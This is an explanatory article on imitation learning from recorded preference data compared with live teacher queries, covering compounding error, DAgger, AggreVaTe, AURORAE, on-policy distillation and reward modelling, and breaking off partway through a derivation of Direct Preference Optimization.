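# Imitation learning from recorded preference data instead of live questions to the teacher: benefits, limits and distribution shift

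## What does it mean to imitate a teacher from recorded preferences?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a behaviour from a teacher. The teacher can be a person, another program or an existing model. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward, which is a number that scores the learner's actions. The learner tries to raise this number by trial and error. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a score. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who can show a robot how firmly to grasp a wet cup but can't express the right grip as a formula.

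Besides demonstrating a task, a teacher can compare two attempts and pick the better one. Judging requires less skill than demonstrating, because the teacher has to recognise a good attempt but need not be able to produce one. Judgements can also be stored, so a developer with a few thousand on file can train a learner months later without the teacher. However, the file contains only recorded behaviour, and a learner that changes during training may start doing things that nobody ever judged.

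### A robot arm and a language model

Gymnasium's *Pusher* is a simulated task in which a jointed arm has to push a cylinder to a fixed goal. At every step, the controlling program reads 23 numbers that give the angles and speeds of seven joints and the positions of the fingertip, the cylinder and the goal. It then outputs a torque for each joint. An episode lasts five seconds and has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds each.

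Those 23 numbers are the *state*, the situation in which the learner chooses an action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts that rule. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in an episode, here 100. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the teacher produced, so it contains the torques the teacher chose at each step. A *comparison* is a single label recording which of two trajectories, shorter segments or actions the teacher prefers.

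Pusher has a reward that penalises the distance from cylinder to goal, the distance from fingertip to cylinder (at half the weight) and large torques. In imitation learning, researchers withhold this reward from the learner and use it to measure how well the learner did.

The same terms apply to language models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text written so far as the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and the full answer as the trajectory. A comparison then records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Physics determines where the cylinder rolls after the arm moves, whereas a language model's next state is always the previous text with the new token appended.

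### What can be live and what can be missing

The word "offline" covers several situations, because three things can each be available during training or missing:

- the environment, in which the learner can try an action and observe what follows;
- a teacher who labels old behaviour, meaning recordings from before training began;
- a teacher who labels new behaviour, meaning what the current learner has just done.

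In *PAWS* (2026), a method for simulated robot-arm tasks, the learner gets only a fixed dataset from four policies of varying quality, with 50 or 500 comparisons. It can neither question the teacher nor act in the environment. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) keeps the live teacher but also learns without access to the environment. Its method, OPAL, searches old recordings for informative pairs of segments and replays them to a person, who chooses the better segment in each pair.

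*An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019) describes a way to learn a user's preferences from demonstrations. Policies that copied the demonstrations had often done significantly worse than the demonstrations themselves, so the designers treated each demonstrated choice as a set of comparisons, with the user preferring the chosen option to those passed over in the same state. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts which behaviour the teacher would prefer, and then let the learner practise using the model's scores. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In DAgger, the teacher keeps supplying the right action at states the learner has reached.

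| Method | Environment | Teacher on old behaviour | Teacher on the learner's new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PAWS* | absent | absent | absent |
| OPAL, by Shin and colleagues | absent | live | absent |
| *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* | live | absent | absent |
| DAgger, by Ross and colleagues | live | absent | live |

A learner that imitates a teacher from recorded preferences cannot ask the teacher new questions. Such learners can still differ greatly, depending on whether they have access to a live environment. A learner with access can try new actions and see what they lead to, but has to guess whether the teacher would approve, while a learner without access has to guess the outcomes as well.

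A language model can nearly always interact with its environment during training, because appending a token takes only computing time. It can write as many new answers as its developer will pay for, and every prefix it reaches is a real state that it will also encounter in use. These new answers lack only the teacher's labels. Conversation is a partial exception, because the next state includes whatever the other person types. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that trials with live humans may be prohibitively expensive at the scale that training requires.

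### Copying recorded actions

The simplest way to learn from a recording is behaviour cloning, which treats demonstrations as a table of questions and answers. Each recorded state s is a question, and the action a that the teacher took there is the answer. Training looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable:

maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

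Fifty Pusher demonstrations would supply 5,000 such pairs. The learner needs no reward, no environment and no further contact with the teacher, and it can be trained with the same software as any other prediction problem. This convenience helps explain why behaviour cloning is widely used in robotics, as Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

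The weakness is that ordinary prediction assumes the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a policy breaks this assumption by acting, because its actions determine which states come next. Some error is unavoidable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the network may be too small to reproduce the teacher's decisions, and a finite set of demonstrations may leave out variations of the task. If such an error lets the cylinder slip to the left of the fingertip, which the teacher never let happen, no recorded pair resembles the new state. The next torque is then a guess, which probably leads to a state even less like the recorded ones.

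### How errors compound

Let e be the average rate at which the learner picks a different action from the teacher's in states the teacher visits. Ross and Bagnell showed that if each step has a cost of at most 1, the learner's total cost over an episode of H steps exceeds the teacher's by at most e × H². One factor of H arises because the learner has H chances to make a mistake, and the other because an early mistake can add cost at every later step.

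Suppose e = 0.01 and H = 10 steps, or half a second of pushing. If a wrong torque did no harm beyond its own step, the learner would lose 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 steps per episode on average. Under the bound, the average loss can reach 0.01 × 10² = 1 step, ten times as much.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the intuition with a sum. If the error rate e is the same at every step, the first error falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers then loses H − t + 1 steps, including the current one. Over ten steps with e = 0.01, the expected loss is about 0.53 steps. The bound is higher, at 1, because e is an average over the episode, so all the errors may fall on the first step. The learner then goes wrong there in one episode out of ten and loses all ten steps each time.

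A whole Pusher episode has H = 100, so with e = 0.01 the bound e × H² is 100. The learner can lose at most 1 per step, so it can never lose more than 100 in total. The bound is therefore vacuous, since even a policy that knocks the cylinder away at once satisfies it. Rajaraman and colleagues accordingly write the bound as the smaller of H and e × H², which are equal at H = 1/e. Guaranteeing at most ten lost steps out of 100 would require an error rate of one in a thousand.

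The danger can be real even when the bound is vacuous. A learner that always errs on the first step and copies the teacher perfectly in the other 99 recorded states has an error rate of 0.01, yet it can lose the entire episode. If the errors are spread evenly instead, a learner that never recovers loses about 37 of 100 steps on average. Both learners would appear 99% accurate on held-out demonstrations.

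When the learner controls motor torques, its worst-case loss grows faster than quadratically with the number of steps, H. Lazzati and colleagues measure error in this setting as the distance between the learner's action and the teacher's, since two torques are almost never identical. They construct a smooth environment in which a small average distance e leads to a loss on the order of 2^H × e, because each deviation can cause a larger one. In their analysis, the loss again grows quadratically for robots that take target positions as commands.

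*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) comes close to directly testing how often real tasks behave this way, by tracking what happens after an error enters a cloned robot policy. States from which errors clearly died out were uncommon, and errors commonly grew where their growth rate could be determined. The study concludes that standard imitation should not be expected to produce recovery reliably.

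Action chunking, which many current robots use, can reduce compounding error. A chunked policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries them out without looking again. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.9% for policies that choose one action at a time and 89.2% for chunked ones. They attribute part of the gap to reduced compounding error, since chunked policies act on older observations, which date from before much drift had built up and so look more like the recording. The rest of the gap has other causes, such as human demonstrators pausing in ways that a single observation cannot reveal.

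*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes a serious theoretical case that the square is too pessimistic. It analyses how far the learner's whole trajectories depart from the teacher's, rather than the error rate per step. If the teacher is deterministic and the learner uses the same network at every step, and that network can represent the teacher's policy, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows only in proportion to H. If the total reward also stays on a fixed scale, the number need not grow with H at all. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not increase with longer episodes. The pattern for text generation was similar but less clean.

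Human teachers rarely meet the first condition. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when the teacher's choices are partly random and every step carries its own reward. The compounding argument is best read as a warning that low error on recorded data does not guarantee good performance when the learner acts on its own. How much performance suffers depends on whether the learner can recover from small mistakes in the task and on what the recording contains.

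### Distribution shift and coverage

A policy's *state distribution* is how often it visits each state. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the states (or answers) in the recorded data and those the learner produces. Examples include the slipped cylinder and a language model that trains on comparisons between another model's answers, then begins to write in a style that appears in none of those answers.

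Learning from preferences often aims for the distribution shift that behaviour cloning causes by accident. Levine and colleagues observe that a learner must act differently from its data to outperform it, so it has to work out what would happen if it did something nobody recorded. As the learner gets better at exploiting what it has learned, its behaviour may move further from what the data covers.

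*Coverage* is how well the recording represents the situations a given policy would reach or the responses it would give, so it depends on the policy. A thousand flawless pushes cover the teacher's behavior very well but may poorly represent the situations a clumsy learner gets into. A smaller set that includes slips and recoveries could serve that learner better. Theorists measure coverage with concentrability coefficients, which compare how often a policy reaches a situation or gives a response with how often it appears in the data.

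Recorded data can cover a behaviour without showing it in full. Shin and colleagues started from recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points. From a small number of comparisons, the robot learned to circle counter-clockwise, which no recording showed. Levine and colleagues give a cooking example, in which a robot with experience of one soup with onions and meat, and another with carrots and cucumbers, can probably make one with onions and carrots.

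### From comparisons to rewards

A demonstration tells the learner what to do in a state. A comparison is thinner, and the learner needs some assumption about how the teacher's choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each behaviour a reward r and sets the probability that the teacher prefers A to B to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

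The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. It equals one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other's. For a segment of behaviour, Shin and colleagues define r as the sum of a learned reward over the states in the segment. They adjust the reward model until it gives the recorded choices a high probability.

Suppose a teacher compares two one-second clips of the arm, 20 steps each, and cares only about the distance in metres from cylinder to goal. The cylinder is on average 0.10 metres from the goal in clip A and 0.15 in clip B. The rewards differ by 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the model predicts that the teacher picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, and picks the worse clip the other 27% of the time. If the same gap lasts for a full episode of 100 steps, the difference is 5 and the probability of picking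 A rises to 99.3%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips. Clips at 0.40 and 0.45 metres would give the same 73%, so a comparison doesn't show whether either attempt was good. The reward model is fitted only to the recorded pairs, so its score for a cylinder that has slipped somewhere new is an extrapolation beyond anything the teacher has labelled.

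## What does a live teacher provide, and what does it cost?

A learner with a live teacher can ask for help in whatever state it has just reached, even one reached by mistake. This is called a *live query*. The teacher may answer with the right action, the eventual cost of an action, or a comparison between two actions. The guarantees depend on the form of the answer.

### Labels for the learner's own states

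DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues designed to stop small errors from compounding, works in rounds:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the resulting states and actions, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The teacher goes through the states the learner visited and labels each with the action the teacher would have taken there.
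4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and retrains the learner on the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

If the Pusher arm lets the cylinder slip to the left of the fingertip in one round, the pool will contain the right torque for a slipped cylinder. Early learners also reach many states by mistake that a better learner would never see. The developer can limit this by letting the teacher control a random share of the steps and shrinking that share each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the teacher controls only the first round, often works best.

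The guarantee is that the learner's total cost over H steps exceeds the teacher's by at most u × H × e. Here e is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the teacher in the states *the learner* visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof uses a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the teacher finishes the episode. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner and teacher disagree at that step, and then by at most u. It takes H such moves to get from a run controlled entirely by the teacher to one controlled entirely by the learner. With e = 0.01, H = 100 and u = 2, the learner loses at most 2 steps, compared with a bound of all 100 for behaviour cloning. DAgger adds a constant to this bound and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional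 to u × H.

However, u is small only if the teacher can recover. A teacher may be able to nudge a slipped cylinder back within two steps, but can't recover one that has rolled off the table. In the worst case, u grows with H and the bound is quadratic again. Also, e now covers the learner's states as well as the teacher's, so the learner has to imitate the teacher across a wider and probably harder range of situations.

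### The cost of an action

DAgger treats all disagreements between the learner and the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a learner that drives along the edge of a cliff. If it drives off the cliff, the teacher's label for every remaining step is to keep going straight, which is very easy to copy. So the learner could agree with the teacher at 99 steps out of 100 and still have chosen the worst possible policy.

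Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, trains on the teacher's *reward-to-go*, written Q, which is the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and then following a stated policy, here the teacher's. (Ross and Bagnell use costs instead of rewards, so in their version lower is better.) The learner acts until a randomly chosen step and tries some action, and then the teacher takes control for the rest of the episode. The total reward from that step onwards becomes one training example. After many episodes, the learner trains to choose actions with a high reward-to-go, and it avoids the cliff because even the teacher does badly after going over it.

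As the rounds continue, the learner's excess cost falls to at most H × c, where c is the average extra cost-to-go of the best policy the learner can represent, compared with always choosing the action with the lowest cost-to-go. The factor u no longer appears because c already reflects how serious each mistake is.

This information takes many episodes to collect. Fifty Pusher episodes would give DAgger 5,000 labels, one for each step. If the teacher has to demonstrate an action's cost by finishing the episode, the same fifty episodes would give AggreVaTe only 50 numbers, each for a single action.

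AggreVaTe can also fail when the teacher is much more skilled than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The teacher drives the narrow road easily, so its cost-to-go is lower there. A learner trained on these costs also takes the narrow road, but it can't steer precisely enough and eventually falls, although it could have driven the long road safely.

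### Comparisons between actions

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) introduces AURORAE, an algorithm whose teacher only has to say which of two actions is better. The learner never sees the reward, the teacher's own action or the value of Q.

They model the teacher's answers with the teacher's reward-to-go. In state s, the teacher prefers action a to action b with probability

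P(a preferred to b) = φ(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)),

where φ converts a difference into a probability. If φ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to single actions. In effect, the teacher says which action it would rather have behind it if it had to finish the episode. The analysis scales the differences to lie between −1 and 1, so with a logistic φ a difference of 0.5 gives the better action a 62% chance of winning, and even the largest difference gives only 73%. A single answer is weak evidence, and the learner has to combine many.

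To do so, the learner starts with a class of preference functions, each of which predicts how strongly the teacher would prefer any action to any other in any state. A separate predictor gives a running estimate of these preferences and updates after every answer. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It keeps the functions that are still consistent with the data. For each function, it takes the difference between the function's prediction and the running estimate on every comparison asked so far, squares these differences and adds them up. A function stays in the set if the total is at most a tolerance, β.
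2. It finds the best action in the current state according to each remaining function. These actions are the candidates.
3. If there is only one candidate, the learner takes that action without asking. If there are several, it draws two and asks the teacher to compare them.
4. After a query, it carries out one of the two actions at random and moves to the next state.

Sekhari and colleagues set β high enough that the true preference function stays in the set with high probability. If it does, and only one candidate action remains, that action is the teacher's top-rated one, so the learner has no need to ask about it. Suppose the arm can push left, right or straight ahead, and all the remaining functions rank "left" first. They may still differ on how much better it is, or on which of the other two is worse, but the learner doesn't need that information.

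The learner runs a separate copy of this procedure for each of the H steps in an episode. At first it draws candidate actions with equal probability. Once its accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold, it favours actions that the predictor rates highly and tries the others with lower probability.

### How many questions are enough?

Sekhari and colleagues measure success by *regret*, which is the teacher's expected reward minus the learner's, added up over all T training episodes. With A possible actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

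regret ≤ H × min(√(A × β × T), A² × β² × d / Δ) − Adv

queries ≤ H × min(T, A³ × β³ × d² / Δ²).

The *gap*, Δ, is the smallest difference in Q between the best and second-best actions across all states. The *eluder dimension*, d, measures how complicated the class of preference functions is. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of comparisons in which the earlier answers never fully determine the next one. The term Adv, which can only reduce the regret, is what allows the learner to beat its teacher.

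The first entry in each minimum covers the worst case, in which the learner may ask at every step and its total regret grows with the square root of T. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth. The second entry hardly grows with T, because for the usual choices of φ the tolerance β increases only logarithmically. If the teacher's preferences are clear and the function class is simple, the learner asks a limited number of questions and rarely needs more. Halving the gap Δ can quadruple the number of questions. For single-step tasks, Sekhari and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that the dependence on Δ and T can't improve by more than logarithmic factors.

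These bounds apply to idealised problems, and the paper leaves practical implementations to future work. It assumes that the function class contains the teacher's true preference function and that each state has a finite number of actions, one of them clearly best. Pusher's torques vary continuously, so it has infinitely many actions, and the best is barely better than the next best. The bounds are little use for such a task unless someone first reduces the torques to a short list.

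### The performance difference lemma

An action's *advantage* is how much its reward-to-go exceeds the average under the stated policy. If the teacher can expect a total of 10 from some state onwards, and pushing left before handing over to the teacher gives 10.5, then pushing left has an advantage of 0.5. The performance difference lemma relates these one-step advantages to the reward for whole episodes:

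learner's expected reward − teacher's expected reward = the sum, over steps 1 to H, of the average of A(s, a).

A(s, a) is the advantage under the *teacher's* policy, but the average is over the *learner's* states and actions. The equation is exact, and the handover argument behind DAgger's bound also proves it.

With only a recording of the teacher, a developer can average the advantage of the learner's actions over the recorded states, but the lemma uses the average over the states that the learner visits. Suppose the average is −0.01 in the recorded states and −0.2 in the states the learner visits. Over 100 steps, the developer would estimate a loss of 1, but the actual loss would be 20. Live queries are valuable because the learner asks them in the states it visits.

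The lemma also explains the term Adv. At any step, the advantage of the learner's action equals the best available advantage minus whatever the learner loses by not choosing the best action. Adding this up over an episode gives

teacher's reward − learner's reward = (total lost by not choosing the best action) − (total of the best available advantages).

AURORAE's questions reduce the first total. Each step adds its share of this loss, which gives the bound its factor H. The second total, summed over the training episodes, is Adv. Adv can't be negative, because the teacher's choices have an average advantage of zero, so the best action in a state has an advantage of at least zero. If the teacher always takes the action with the highest Q, Adv is zero and the guarantee is only that the learner can match the teacher. If the teacher is inconsistent and the best action is 0.05 better than the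 teacher's average choice at each of 100 steps, a learner that has found the best actions earns 5 more per episode than the teacher.

DAgger has no such guarantee, since it copies the teacher's actions, including the errors. AggreVaTe can also outperform a flawed teacher, but it has to observe costs. Comparisons are enough because the learner only needs to know which action has the highest Q.

### Does the learner need a live teacher?

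The case against live queries is stronger than the older theory suggested. As the previous section explained, Foster and colleagues showed that the performance lost by copying a deterministic teacher does not always grow with the square of the horizon.

As an example, a task might have 100 steps (H = 100), a reward of up to 1 per step, 1,000 demonstrations, and a class of policies whose size has a logarithm of 10. Ignoring constant factors, the older bound on the loss is H² × 10 / 1,000 = 100, which is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway. The newer bound is H × 10 / 1,000 = 1. DAgger's equivalent bound is u × H × 10 / 1,000, which is 2 if u = 2, so copying recorded actions has at least as good a guarantee.

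Foster and colleagues prove that, without extra assumptions about the class of policies, no method with live access to the teacher can improve on this kind of copying in the worst case. Live access can still help if the learner uses a separate policy for each step. They think it probably helps in practice too, and that the theory is too coarse to explain why.

This puzzle is pressing for language models. In *on-policy distillation*, the model being trained writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. The model being trained adjusts its probabilities to match. This method applies DAgger's idea with more informative labels, and developers have often found that it works better than training on text the teacher wrote.

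Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the explanation is noise. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and a corrupting policy with probability η. The learner sees only the mixture but is judged against the good policy. They prove that the number of samples needed to learn from recorded trajectories can grow like (1 − η)^−(H+2), which is exponential in the horizon H. With live queries, the number their algorithm NAIL needs grows only like H² / (1 − η)².

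With η = 0.2 and H = 100, the first expression is about 7.7 billion and the second is 15,625. Neither is a full sample count, because both leave out factors for accuracy and the size of the policy class. They differ so much because a 100-step recording has only about a one in five billion chance of containing no corrupted step. If a single corrupted action leads away from the right path, the later states on that path almost never appear in the recording. A live learner can go to those states itself and question the teacher there repeatedly, and in each state four out of five answers come from the good policy.

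The theorem for NAIL assumes that the learner knows η and the corrupting policy. A second algorithm drops this assumption but requires a deterministic clean teacher and noise that is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on particular actions. The exponential lower bound is a worst case, and particular tasks may be easier.

The experiments show that live access alone is not enough. In one, small language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out intermediate steps. The noisy teacher corrupted each token with probability 0.2 until it made its first error, then corrupted every token after that. Versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing even after more than a million interactions. The main difference between the two live methods was that NAIL's learner always wrote its most probable token during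 training, whereas standard distillation drew tokens at random.

Sriraman and colleagues also tested a teacher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Live methods clearly beat behaviour cloning there, even with normal teacher settings. When the researchers raised the randomness until the teacher scored 0%, only one variant of NAIL learned anything useful.

### A challenge from better tuning

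Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, argue that much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation comes from comparing it with poorly tuned alternatives. They trained several specialist teachers from each of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to combine the specialists' skills in one learner that started from the same original model. They tuned each method separately. For training on recorded text, they kept only the answers and task runs in which a teacher had succeeded.

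The methods performed almost equally on the skills the teachers had learned. With the 8-billion-parameter model, training on recorded text recovered 98.2% of the teachers' gains on a mixture of mathematics, instruction following and agentic tasks, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9%. On three agentic tasks, the figures were 99.0% and 99.3%, respectively.

Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons of on-policy distillation and training on recorded text, tuning the learning rate for both methods and filtering the teacher's text. The table gives on-policy distillation's lead in percentage points.

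| Published comparison | Task | Lead as published | Lead after tuning and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | mathematics, code and instruction following | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | school mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | text-based household tasks | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | harder mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The lead shrank in every case but did not disappear. The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table, because in three of the four reruns (all but SKD) Xie and colleagues chose settings on the same benchmarks they used to report results. Their main experiments avoided this problem by using separate validation data.

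These results are compatible with the noisy-teacher theorem. Filtering removes the failed trajectories that make a noisy recording hard to learn from, and it raised the recovery from recorded text by 6.5 points on the mixed tasks and 7.0 on the agentic ones. It works only if the answers can be checked and the teacher succeeds reasonably often, so it would have left nothing from the GSM8K teacher that scored 0%. The learner in the main experiments also started from the same model as its teachers, so it could probably represent what they did, as the theorem by Foster and colleagues requires.

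The choice of method mattered more when Xie and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter learner larger teachers, with 8 billion parameters. On the agentic tasks, training on recorded text recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. But training on recorded text also lowered the learner's scores on unrelated benchmarks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 points for on-policy distillation.

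The theory behind live queries also assumes that the teacher's advice is as good in the learner's states as in its own. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, question this for long chains of reasoning. They compared a teacher model's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after a smaller learner's text, and found that the difference grew with the length of the text. The teacher also consistently gave the learner's tokens a lower probability than the learner did. Some of this is what a good teacher should do with bad reasoning, but low probabilities alone don't tell the learner how to continue.

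One method lets the learner write until the teacher assigns its steps too low a probability. The teacher then continues from the last sound step. The training text keeps the learner's mistake and adds the correction. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average, which suggests that some live questions come too late to be useful.

All of these language-model experiments recorded the teacher's text, which shows the learner what to write at each step. A comparison carries less information, so the near-tie that Xie and colleagues found doesn't show that recorded preferences can replace a live teacher as well as recorded text can.

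### What recording saves

The most obvious benefit of recorded data is that it saves the teacher's time. Sekhari and colleagues note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human judgements, with only around 30,000 pieces of human feedback. In Pusher, a learner that asked at every step would need that many answers in 300 episodes, or 25 minutes of simulated time. At five seconds per answer, one person would take about 42 hours to give them.

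The learner would also have to wait for each answer, since Pusher's steps last 0.05 seconds and nobody can answer 20 questions a second. Recorded comparisons avoid this delay because many people can label them in parallel before training starts. But recording comparisons doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed. AURORAE skips questions whose answers it can already work out, while people who label a dataset in advance can't know which comparisons will be uninformative for a future learner.

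Using recorded data also avoids trial runs by an unfinished policy. Ross and colleagues point out that DAgger's first policies may make many more mistakes than later ones, and AURORAE's learner by design carries out one of two actions without knowing which is better. A crash in a simulator does no harm, but on a real mountain road a developer would prefer recordings of a careful driver, even though they contain few recoveries from near-accidents.

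For language models, the clearest figures are for computing time. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues used 25.9 GPU-hours to train on recorded text from the mixed tasks and 383.3 for on-policy distillation, or 14.8 times as many. For the three agentic tasks, they used 18.0 and 415.8, or 23.1 times as many. These totals leave out the computing needed to generate the teacher's text, which is done only once.

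Consulting the teacher accounts for very little of the difference in training time between live and recorded teaching. Generating the learner's answers, including its interaction with the task environments, took 86.5% to 96.0% of the time in each step of on-policy distillation, and the teacher's scoring and the update to the learner fit within the rest. A developer who stops asking the teacher but still has the learner write new answers, for instance to score them with a reward model, will therefore save little time.

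Recorded text saves more compute when a developer trains more than once, which is nearly always, because every run can reuse the same text, whereas a live teacher has to score new answers each time. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the learning rate alone changed the validation score of models trained on recorded text by up to 11.3 points, so trying several values was essential. Five full runs on the mixed tasks would take about 130 GPU-hours with recorded text and over 1,900 with on-policy distillation.

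A fixed dataset also lets the developer inspect the teacher's work and remove bad examples before any learner trains on them. In the rerun of ReOPD, filtering kept 5,071 of 6,335 recorded trajectories. But in the rerun of SKD, filtering lowered the score by 0.8 points, possibly because it removed every problem the teacher had failed to solve, leaving the learner with a narrower set of questions.

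## How is a policy trained from recorded preferences?

A comparison ranks two pieces of behaviour, but a policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. To train a policy from comparisons, some developers fit a reward model to them and then search for a policy that scores well on it. Others fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a neural network that outputs a single number. For language models, developers often start from a copy of the model they want to train and add a layer that outputs a score, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each recorded comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Its loss is

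loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all comparisons as small as possible.

In the earlier Pusher example, clip A's reward was 1 higher than clip B's, so the teacher picked A 73% of the time. With that difference, the loss is 0.31 when the teacher picks A and 1.31 when the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks A in 73 of 100 comparisons, a difference of 1 gives the lowest average loss. A larger difference would reduce the loss on those 73 comparisons but increase the loss on the other 27 by more in total.

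Some datasets also let the teacher declare a tie. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. Judging when to stop training is harder. According to *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), human comparisons are scarce, so many developers stop once the reward model reaches a set accuracy instead of validating it on separate comparisons.

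### Optimising a policy against the reward model

If the learner has a live environment, it can practise:

1. The learner acts in the environment or writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores the results.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. The learner repeats the process with the new policy, while the reward model stays fixed.

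Language-model developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The learner then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the learner's own answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a difference of 1 nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, or about 2.72. If the divergence is 3 nats and the weight β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the learner near answers that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

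Without a live environment, the learner has to use recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. OPAL, the method by Shin and colleagues, works this way:

1. The reward model scores every recorded transition, including those that appear in no comparison.
2. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm uses these scores to estimate Q, the reward-to-go of each action.
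3. The algorithm trains a policy to favour actions with a high Q.

For the second step, the algorithm relies on the fact that the reward-to-go of an action equals its immediate reward plus the value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′).

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the total reward the learner can expect from there. The discount factor γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The third step is often weighted behaviour cloning, in which each recorded action gets the weight exp((Q − V) / α). The difference Q − V is the action's advantage. An action with an advantage of 0.5 gets 1.6 times the weight of an average action when α = 1 and 148 times when α = 0.1, so a smaller α makes the learner more selective about which recorded actions it copies.

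A reward model trained on a small number of labels can score a much larger set of recordings. Five hundred comparisons between 20-step Pusher clips cover at most 20,000 steps, while 1,000 recorded episodes contain 100,000. The at least 80,000 steps that nobody judged get their scores from the reward model.

However, this approach can involve up to four separate networks, by Hejna and Sadigh's count, and errors in the reward model carry over into the Q-function and then into the policy. In the language-model version, the learner also has to generate new answers throughout training, which takes a lot of compute.

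### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO starts from the same KL-regularised objective but ends with a loss that depends only on the policy and the recorded pairs. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* derives this loss in four steps.

**1. Find the best policy for a given reward.** For each prompt, define a policy π* by

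π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using this definition to replace r in the objective turns the objective into

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the learner's policy π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one has a reward 0.2 higher, then with β = 0.1 the best policy makes that answer exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

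This formula can't produce a policy by itself, because a language model can write far too many different answers for anyone to compute Z(x).

**2. Write the reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x).

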